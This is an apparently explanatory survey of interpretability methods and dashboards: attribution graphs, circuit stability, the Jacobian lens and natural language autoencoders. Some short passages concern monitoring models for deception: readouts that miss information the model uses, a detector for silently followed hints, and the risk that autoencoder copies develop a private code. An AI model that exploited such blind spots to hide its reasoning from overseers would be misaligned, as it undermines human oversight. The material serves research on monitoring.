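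A *quantile dotplot* shows a distribution as a fixed number of equally likely outcomes, each drawn as a dot, so viewers can judge probabilities by counting. Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) designed it to show bus arrival times on a phone. People's probability estimates varied about 1.15 times less than with a smooth curve, a modest gain. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) later tested decisions by having people choose repeatedly when to leave for a bus, with rewards for good timing. People shown 50 dots earned 97% of the best possible payoff, 5 percentage points more than people shown no uncertainty. People who read the uncertainty as text did less well, and their results depended on which probability the text stated.

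A bus arrival time can take many values, but a prompt is either medical or not, so the nearest equivalent for the medicine panel would be 25 dots with 18 filled in. This would show that about 7 in 25 similar prompts are not medical. Nobody in these experiments was reading a probe, so applying the results to dashboards is an extrapolation.

No single format is best for every purpose. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2021) compared intervals, smooth curves, animations and quantile dotplots, and asked people both to estimate the size of an effect and to decide whether it was worth paying for. The designs that produced the least biased estimates did not produce the best decisions. Marking the average could also make people's answers worse, because they relied on the distance between averages and neglected the spread.

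Makers may hesitate to show uncertainty for fear of losing their users' trust. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether showing uncertainty lowers trust in five experiments with 5,780 people, using facts such as unemployment figures. A numerical range made people see a figure as less certain but lowered their trust in it only slightly. A vague verbal statement that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

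## Attribution graphs and the parts they cannot explain

A feature page or a probe describes one part of a model's state. An *attribution graph* shows how multiple features combine to produce the next token for one prompt, with a node for each active feature and an arrow, or *edge*, for each effect of one feature on another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presented the method at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Unlike the medicine panel, an attribution graph displays some of its own gaps, as nodes that stand for computation the method could not explain.

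### From a prompt to a graph

The neurons in a model's MLPs are hard to interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues replace them with features from a *transcoder*. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but where an SAE rewrites an activation, a transcoder takes the vector that enters an MLP and predicts the vector that comes out. In the *cross-layer* version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

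$$a_\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x_\ell), \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a_k$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ lists the feature activations, and $\hat{y}_\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero, and a penalty during training keeps most activations at zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

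A *replacement model* is the original model with these features in place of its MLPs. It only approximates the original. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original had answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a closer copy, the *local replacement model*, for each prompt they study. They add the difference between the true and predicted MLP outputs as an error term. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each position draws on earlier ones) and the model's rescaling factors at their values for that prompt. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original, but the error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that both models reach the answer in the same way.

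With attention and rescaling fixed, each feature has a linear effect on the input to later ones. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes between them through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. Leaving aside constant terms, the edges into a feature add up to its activation, provided that the total is above the threshold.

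*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to an unfinished sentence that calls for the capital of the state Dallas is in. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues it with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital. Both routes lead to "Austin". The researchers conclude that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, although they also found a shortcut operating alongside this route.

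The table below gives invented numbers for a miniature version of this graph, with one feature on each route. The Texas feature has an activation of $7.5 + 2.5 = 10$ and a weight of 0.5 on the score for "Austin", so the edge between them is 5.

| Source | Target | Edge | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token "Dallas" | Texas feature | 7.5 | 75% |
| Error node 1 | Texas feature | 2.5 | 25% |
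| Token "capital" | Say-a-capital feature | 4.8 | 80% |
| Error node 2 | Say-a-capital feature | 1.2 | 20% |
| Texas feature | Score for "Austin" | 5.0 | 50% |
| Say-a-capital feature | Score for "Austin" | 3.0 | 30% |
| Error node 3 | Score for "Austin" | 2.0 | 20% |

### Error nodes and the two scores

An *error node* represents the part of an MLP's output that the features did not reproduce. It has arrows going out but none coming in, so a viewer who traces the answer backwards has to stop there. Sometimes it is obvious that the graph cannot explain the answer. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled capitals, for a macro that would steal passwords, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

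Two scores summarise how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both start from the shares in the last column of the table, which come from the absolute sizes of the edges. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If the matrix $N$ holds all the shares, the total influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

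The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the answer that starts at the prompt's tokens and not at an error node. In the miniature graph it is

$$0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.615$$

The *completeness score* measures how much of each node's direct input comes from features or tokens, and gives more weight to nodes with more influence on the answer. The score for "Austin" has a weight of 1, the Texas feature 0.5 and the say-a-capital feature 0.3:

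$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.5 + 0.3} \approx 0.79$$

Completeness is more lenient than the replacement score because it measures each step separately, while the replacement score falls with every extra step at which an error can enter. Ameisen and colleagues compare two graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The graph for the cross-layer transcoder has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph for separate transcoders at each layer has scores of 0.78 and 0.37.

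Most of the difference between the scores of 0.61 and 0.37 probably comes from path length. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If features supply about 80% of the input at each step, the share remaining after 2.3 steps is $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$. At 78% per step, the share remaining after 3.7 steps is about 0.40. Both results are close to the listed scores.

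A replacement score of 0.61 does not mean that the graph has a 61% chance of being right. It also doesn't mean that a person understands 61% of the computation, since a feature counts as explained even if nobody can say what it represents. The calculation uses absolute values, so the score doesn't show whether the errors supported the answer or worked against it.

### What pruning removes

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the software prunes it. It ranks nodes by their influence on the answer and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of that influence. It then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the reduced graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand.

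The pruning threshold has a large effect on the graph's size and completeness score. For a prompt about the acronym of an invented security group, the default threshold of 0.8 leaves 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. Raising the threshold to 0.95 leaves 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, while lowering it to 0.7 leaves 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58. Pruned nodes count as errors in this score, so a simpler graph scores lower.

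Pruning can also hide the error nodes, because the pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published makes no exception for them. In the miniature graph, the two tokens and two features account for 79% of the total influence, and adding the largest error node would raise this to 90%. With a threshold of 80%, the software would keep the tokens and features and drop all three error nodes. The viewer would see a graph in which every arrow leads back to the prompt, although 38.5% of the influence on the answer came from errors. The completeness score would still be 0.79, so it needs to stay on the screen when the error nodes disappear.

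### Failures that neither the nodes nor the scores reveal

Error nodes mark only what the transcoder missed in the MLPs. The graph treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it can show what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer, but omits how the model chose that position. Researchers know from simpler models that certain attention heads find the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but doesn't show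 how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Neither score is designed to detect this gap, because both measure how much influence comes from error nodes, and a fixed attention pattern is not an error node. A graph with a completeness of 0.95 could still omit the decisive step, and a viewer who had learned to check the score might trust that graph more than one with visible gaps.

Newer methods try to fill this gap. OpenMOSS has added interpretable attention features to build "complete replacement models", and Neuronpedia can now generate graphs from them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) traces why each attention head attends to a particular position, without using a replacement model. Its method breaks down the vectors that determine attention into signals from earlier components, and removes the strongest signals until the head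 no longer attends there. A language model could describe 63% of these signals in GPT-2 Small well enough to tell real examples from random ones, but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a feature can matter because something suppressed it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names and questions suppress the features for being unable to answer. To explain why the model invents an answer about an unfamiliar person, researchers need to know why these "can't answer" features stayed inactive, but the graph omits them. Ameisen and colleagues identified them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Users can add an inactive feature to a graph, but they first have to suspect that it matters, and there are millions to choose from.

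The replacement model can also simplify a process that the original model carries out in several steps. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph based on separate transcoders contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, which reinforce one another and interact with Denmark features. The cross-layer transcoder merges the chain into features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model uses the longer process, the shorter path is wrong and the graph doesn't show the error.

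Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that this is hard to quantify, that their published examples are success cases, and that even these capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. The figure reflects experienced researchers' judgement about one model and prompts they chose, so it may not apply to other models or prompts. It is still the most useful number to show next to a gallery of successful graphs, because visitors would otherwise expect their own prompts to work as well.

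### Testing a graph by intervention

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so its arrows are only hypotheses about the original model. To test them, researchers change the activations of some features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had labeled and grouped the features before these tests, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

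Some of these tests are almost certain to succeed. In the usual procedure, *constrained patching*, researchers calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers once and hold them fixed. Within this range, one feature's direct effect on another then follows from the same linear weights that produced the graph. The test is more informative for effects that pass through at least one other feature, or for changes in the model's answer, which Lindsey and colleagues consider the most important evidence. A dashboard that marked both direct and indirect effects as "confirmed" would overstate the support for the direct ones.

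The tests are lenient in other ways too. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features well below zero, because setting them to zero changed the answer too little. They usually tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the strongest effect. They also kept the attention patterns fixed, so the tests miss any effects that a change in attention would have caused.

A result can also match an explanation partly by luck. For $36 + 59$, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The results support a separate route for the last digit, but not the more detailed explanation that this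 route adds the remaining digit to itself when the other is missing.

In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in each graph and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs identify many of the important connections. They also compared how disturbances spread through the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over subsequent layers, so an arrow between neighbouring layers is more trustworthy than a long chain of arrows.

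### Saved and newly generated graphs on Neuronpedia

Anthropic released the method as an open-source library, *circuit-tracer*, which Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed in its fellowship programme. The library calculates the graphs, displays them in a browser and lets users intervene on features. On Neuronpedia, users can do the same without programming. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reported that users had already generated almost 5,000 graphs. At that time the site could generate them only for Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than the ones Anthropic sells.

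The site generates a graph for a visitor's own prompt live, in a few seconds. After the visitor saves it and shares the link, other people see a cached result. The site's menus also offer precomputed graphs, including those from Anthropic's papers on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Visitors cannot recompute the Haiku graphs because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. Researchers can upload graphs made with other software, which appear in the same interface.

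Neuronpedia therefore needs to show where each graph came from, but its file format makes most of this information optional. Its *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* requires only a short name, the model, the prompt and its tokens as metadata. The creation time, the generator's version and the pruning settings may be missing.

The version of the pruning rule can affect which nodes a viewer sees. The pseudocode by Ameisen and colleagues keeps nodes as long as their combined influence stays at or below the threshold, while Neuronpedia's format describes the smallest set of nodes whose combined influence reaches the threshold. In the miniature graph, Neuronpedia's rule would keep the largest error node, which the pseudocode would drop.

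As with stored searches, the labels can be newer than the graph, because Neuronpedia can take them from its feature pages. In June 2025, Lin introduced a method of explaining features that also uses the tokens a feature promotes and the tokens that follow its strongest activations. He made the new explanations the default labels for layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma model. One feature's explanation changed from a mixture of locations, political words and code to "cities", and another's changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8".

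A shared link can include the nodes the sender selected and the groups the sender made from them. A colleague who opens it sees this interpretation first and has to look for the nodes that the sender left out. But Neuronpedia also lets users steer nodes and groups from a graph, so the colleague can test a saved hypothesis live if the site still runs the model.

### How much circuits change when the data change

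Saving a graph ensures that people see the same result, but a new analysis might not reproduce it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this for a related family of methods, which search for a *circuit*, a small part of the network responsible for a task. They studied GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks, including completing a sentence with a year later than the one it mentions.

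The paper's main method, EAP-IG, compares each prompt with an altered version. It estimates an edge's importance by multiplying the difference in activation between the two prompts by a gradient averaged over several steps between them. It then averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the strongest edges. An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so the measured instability does not apply to it directly.

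Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and ran the whole procedure on each. They compared the resulting circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.56 across all models and tasks, which for two circuits of 20 edges each means about 14 shared edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8, which would require about 18.

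Circuits were more stable across fresh sets of prompts from the same source, with an average of 0.79, and across paraphrased prompts, with 0.80. A fresh sample should normally change an average about as much as a bootstrap sample does, so the bootstrap figure of 0.56 may overstate how much circuits would differ between two studies.

The settings mattered even more. For the task about years, changing how EAP-IG combines scores and replaces activations produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The two circuits shared only three edges (Jaccard index 0.086). Yet each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither is preferable by this measure. Méloux and colleagues note that such instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, since some of it may come from limited data or approximation error.

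Part of the variation is real. When Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's effect exactly instead of approximating it with EAP, the effect still varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its average. With the approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Franco and colleagues offer one reason for this. They found that when GPT-2 identifies who receives something in a sentence, it uses different circuits depending on the order of the names. If a data set mixes both orders, the circuit found may depend on how many of each the sample contains, and an averaged circuit may not accurately describe how the model handles either order.

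A dashboard could show this instability on the edges themselves. After $R$ bootstrap runs, the frequency of edge $e$ is

$$f_e = \frac{\text{number of runs whose circuit contains } e}{R}$$

An edge's width could show the strength of its effect, while its opacity and a label such as "62 of 100" could show how often it appears across runs. Viewers would then see which edges depend on the choice of prompts. An edge that appears in every run could still be wrong, because a biased method can make the same mistake each time.

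Frequencies for single edges can also hide alternative circuits. Suppose that the circuit runs only through attention head A in 55 of 100 runs, and only through head B in the other 45. A display of all edges above 50% would show only the route through A. With a 40% cut-off, it would show both routes together, a circuit that no run produced. The dashboard should also let viewers see the most common complete circuits.

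An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so its makers cannot resample a set of prompts to measure uncertainty, and running the same software again would return nearly the same graph. They could instead generate graphs for 20 paraphrases of the prompt and count how often each connection appears. Retraining the transcoder would be a stricter test but would take much more computation. The new features would not correspond one to one with the old ones, so the makers would have to compare groups of features, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

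### From the full graph to the published figure

Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so for publication Ameisen and colleagues combine features with similar roles into *supernodes* and draw a diagram with one box for each. In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features promote the same later features, so grouping them loses little.

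Grouping also corrects for features that are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. A box labelled "say 'during'" would therefore describe the model's behaviour better than any single feature in it, but readers might assume that the model contains one unit that does this.

The groups depend on the researchers' judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They sometimes put a feature with several meanings in a group because one of those meanings fits the prompt. For example, the "Michael Jordan" group in their analysis of a question about his sport contains a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to his name. The labels can also be wrong. Even in arithmetic, the researchers thought a feature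 represented any sum ending in 5, when it was specific to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They noticed the mistake only because they could test the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers.

A box also hides how many features it contains. In the acronym diagram, the box for the letter D stands for six features, while the box for the middle letter, A, stands for one. When the researchers reversed that single feature's activation, the answer hardly changed, and they needed an intervention five times as strong to see an effect. A reader who sees two similar boxes would not expect this difference.

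The published figures omit error nodes, weaker routes and features that the researchers consider necessary but dull, such as those that recognise a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the answer these simplified diagrams explain. A diagram will usually explain less than the pruned graph it is drawn from, so the graph's completeness of 0.70 does not apply to it. Lindsey and colleagues link each figure to the full interactive graph but tell readers they can follow the paper without opening it, so many will see only the simplified version.

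The simplified version can be scored, however. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes software that groups features by how they respond to related prompts. On two graphs about capital cities, the resulting subgraphs had a replacement score of about 0.53 and a completeness of about 0.83. Authors who group features by hand could calculate the same scores for their selection and print them under the figure, with the number of features in each box.

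## Live readouts in words from the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders

People who use feature pages or attribution graphs have to work out what each feature stands for. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 produce words directly instead. The *Jacobian lens* lists single tokens, and a *natural language autoencoder* writes a few short paragraphs. Neuronpedia offers both for open models, and visitors can run them live on their own text. Each live reading depends on a component that researchers fitted beforehand and stored, so a fault in that component can affect every reading.

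### From an activation to a list of words

The plain logit lens often returns meaningless tokens at earlier layers, which arrange information differently from the last one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by estimating how a small change at an intermediate layer typically affects the final layer. A table of such effects is a *Jacobian*. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the earlier vector. The lens uses the average of many Jacobians:

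$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\, t,\, t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Including later positions means that the lens can pick up words the model might say several tokens from now. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. To read an activation, the software multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual output step:

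$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The norm is the model's own rescaling step, and the softmax turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula gives the logit lens.

A miniature example shows the difference. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the unembedding takes the score for "the" from the first and the score for "spider" from the second. A middle layer, however, stores "spider" in the first number, and its activation is $(3, 1)$. The logit lens scores "the" at 3 and "spider" at 1. Now suppose that on the fitting prompts, raising the first number by 1 raised the second number of the final vector by 0.8 on average, while raising the second raised the first by 0.5:

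$$J_\ell h_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 2.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

"Spider" now ranks first. The 0.8 is an average, so the effect could have been 1.6 on half of the fitting prompts and zero on the rest. Gurnee and colleagues average because they want to know what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, not how the model uses it in one context. The activation comes from the viewer's sentence, but the lens translates it into words using average effects measured on other texts.

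An older method, the *tuned lens*, also stores a matrix for each layer, but it is trained to predict the model's final output. On one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed Mars as an intermediate step to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model, and the logit lens produced fragments such as "vah" until about 58%.

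Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the directions the lens finds. They told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the model named it. They then swapped the activation's components along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, and the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

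A further test split the model's representation of each concept into a part that 16 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part contained only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. This is good evidence that the lens finds directions that matter for what the model says. However, the lens captured no more than 10% of the activation variance at any layer.

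The model can also use information that never appears in the list. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue a passage in the past tense, it chose a fitting next word, but "past" was absent from the readouts. When they instead asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. An auditor who finds no suspicious word therefore cannot conclude that the model has no suspicious plan. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for flagging transcripts, but do not claim that monitoring it would be enough.

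### A question about spiders on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia introduces its demo with the question "how many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" A Qwen model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the lens lists "spiders" first. The word appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the lens is not just repeating the input or predicting the output.

Gurnee and colleagues explore such results in a viewer they built for their own research. A table shows the top-ranked token at each position and layer. Selecting a position opens the full ranking at each layer, and selecting a layer shows the rankings across the text. Users can also pin a word and follow its rank on a heatmap. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 counts to five while introspecting, and the lens shows "halfway" and "done" although the model never writes them.

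How to interpret a readout depends on its layer. In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts are mostly noise. The middle layers show intermediate concepts, and the last few show the predicted next token. A viewer who does not know this may look for hidden meaning in the early fragments or mistake an ordinary next-token prediction for an unstated thought.

The table's size is also a problem, because a 20-token prompt in a 64-layer model produces 1,280 top-ranked tokens, and someone looking for a sign of deception has that many chances to find a suggestive word. Pinning the expected word before running the prompt is better, because the reading can then show that the expectation was wrong.

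Neuronpedia's users can also swap words. For the spider question, a user could replace "spider" with "ant" and see whether the answer changes from eight to six. The site's developers found that swaps easily overshot in smaller models, so they had to select fewer layers to get the result they wanted. Selecting fewer layers is sensible, but a user who tries five ranges of layers and reports only the one that worked overstates the evidence, as with the intervention tests on attribution graphs.

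### The stored fit behind a live reading

Neuronpedia provides ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B. When a visitor types a question, the server computes the activations live and multiplies them by a precomputed matrix. The label "live" accurately describes the reading but not the matrix, so the viewer also needs information about the matrix's fit.

The exact model is the most important item. *Miru Tracer Jacobian-Lens Adapters*, the notes published with a set of lenses for an open-source inspection tool, warn that a lens fits only the model it was made for. Two models can have the same number of layers and the same vector length but represent information differently. With the wrong lens, the multiplication would still work and the viewer would see an ordinary-looking list. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a chat demo, guards against this by hiding any lens if it cannot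 run the exact model version the lens was made for. For example, it hides lenses for the base versions of Gemma 4 because chat needs the instruction-tuned versions.

Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of fitting prompts from 1 to 1,000 and found that a lens fitted on 10 outperformed both the logit lens and the tuned lens, with modest gains from adding more. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lenses for eight models, uses only 25. The 10-prompt result comes from a single model, so the makers of other lenses should still check their own.

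Some makers stop fitting once the average stabilizes. Miru Tracer's software processes at least 100 prompts and stops when the relative change in the average, averaged over the last ten prompts, falls below 0.002. This took 376 prompts for Qwen3-0.6B and 479 for Qwen3-4B. According to the notes, convergence does not prove that every readout is correct.

The arithmetic of a running average shows how little the criterion requires. If $X_n$ is the Jacobian for prompt $n$ and $M_n$ is the average so far, then

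$$M_n = M_{n-1} + \frac{X_n - M_{n-1}}{n}$$

Each new prompt changes the average by only $1/n$ of the difference between that prompt's Jacobian and the average, so the changes shrink as $n$ grows even if the prompts never agree. If the software measures change relative to the overall size of the matrices, a change of 0.002 after 376 prompts means that a typical prompt's Jacobian still differed from the average by about $0.002 \times 376 \approx 0.75$, or 75% of the average's size. If the prompts are independent, the sampling error of the average would be about $0.75/\sqrt{376} \approx 0.04$, or 4%, which is twenty times the threshold. A viewer who took 0.002 for the lens's margin of error would therefore be far too confident. Even a perfectly estimated average could give misleading readings for prompts unlike the fitting texts.

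Other settings can also change the list for the same model and sentence. Gurnee and colleagues usually measured effects on the second-to-last layer, since including the last one sometimes added noise. The collection of eight models also contains a second type of lens that calculates the gradients differently and gives cleaner readouts in early layers. Each file in the collection records the model, target layer, number of prompts, data set and code version, so a dashboard could display these details automatically.

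A dashboard also needs a note describing its filters. The Playground's ranked list covers only the model's latest reply and leaves out control markers and whitespace-only tokens. This filtering makes the list easier to read but can remove a clue that the readout is mostly noise.

### A frozen evaluation beside the live view

*The Jacobian lens*, an independent web tutorial, runs the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B in the visitor's browser. Its lens for 23 layers was fitted on 100 Wikipedia passages, which took about 11 hours on a laptop. The page first shows a stored reading, labeled "precomputed offline" with the exact model name. Visitors can click a button to recompute the reading on their own device and see whether the two agree.

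The main example is the unfinished French sentence "La saison après l'été est l'" ("The season after summer is"). In the middle layers, the English word "season" reaches rank 2 with the Jacobian lens but stays at rank 999 or worse with the logit lens. The model still fails to finish the sentence correctly, giving "année" ("year") a probability of 67% and "automne" ("autumn") 2.3%. A readable intermediate word therefore does not show that the model has solved the problem.

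The tutorial's makers point out that a live demo "can cherry-pick", so they also publish results on six sets of test prompts from Gurnee and colleagues. Each prompt requires a known intermediate word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The score depends on the best rank $r$ that the word reaches at any of the 23 layers. If the scale runs from rank 1 to rank $K$, a word contributes

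$$1 - \frac{\log r}{\log K}$$

or zero if it never reaches rank $K$. With $K = 1{,}000$, for example, rank 1 would earn 1 point, rank 10 would earn 0.67 and rank 100 would earn 0.33.

| Test set | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Questions with several steps | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Several languages | 0.484 | 0.265 |
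| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The Jacobian lens does better on all six sets, as it did in the original tests on Sonnet 4.5. Both lenses find almost nothing on the last two. The scores can't show whether the lens is at fault or whether a model this small never works out the intermediate word, in which case no lens could find it.

The evaluation also shows that the Jacobian lens's advantage is less consistent than the French example suggests. At layer 17, where that advantage was greatest, the Jacobian lens ranked the intermediate word higher than the logit lens did in 59.5% of cases. The logit lens did at least as well in the other 40% or so. The table has no confidence intervals or null baseline, so it supports the comparison between the lenses better than it supports any single score.

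The tutorial gives the versions of the lens and results files and the command that reproduces the table, so the results count as frozen. If the makers refit the lens, they will have to rerun the evaluation or state that the table describes the older version.

The makers also list the limits of the live view. The pinned ranks follow only one spelling of a word, so a concept split across several tokens is tracked by its first piece. The text accompanying the French example puts "summer" near rank 2, but the pinned spelling never gets above rank 12. The list does not show how its words relate to one another. The first third of the model is noisy, so the default view hides layers 1 to 5. The makers call their work a partial reproduction because they tested only readouts and did not repeat the swaps.

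Even these careful notes wrongly describe Anthropic's results as a band about 25 layers wide with readouts stable to within 10%. In the original paper, 25 is roughly the number of lens directions active at one time, and 10% is the largest share of an activation's variance that the lens captures. A visitor who relied on the notes would think Anthropic had measured how stable the readouts are.

Outside researchers have drawn mixed conclusions about the Jacobian lens. One reviewer Anthropic invited to comment on the paper replicated several of its results on Qwen3.6-27B, and considered the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less so for confirming them. Another researcher used Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when the model had silently followed a hint. The detector scored 0.746 on new data, and a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.690. The difference was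 smaller than the researcher had required in advance. Gurnee and colleagues themselves say that the logit lens captures much of the same content in later layers, and that they can't make sense of some of their own readouts.

### Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder

The Jacobian lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words. The collection of eight models addresses this with a list of 13,731 words and phrases for Qwen3.6-27B, including "ice cream" and "New Zealand". Even with longer entries, such a list cannot show who did what to whom.

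Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model under study to produce full sentences. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description of it. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for a small difference between the original $h$ and the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. The main score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation:

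$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The published autoencoders score 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would produce. The score is calculated only from activations, not from the text, so 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the sentences are true.

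*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog commentary, notes that this objective does not require English. The two copies could develop a private code, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this mainly with a warm start. They first have Claude Opus 4.5 read ordinary passages and write what a language model might be "thinking" at the end of each, then train both copies on these summaries. This alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They also penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

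To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor apparently relies on the text's ordinary meaning.

The method gave researchers a useful lead when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation where it switched to Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, even before the user's message mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data.

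### How much of the description is invented

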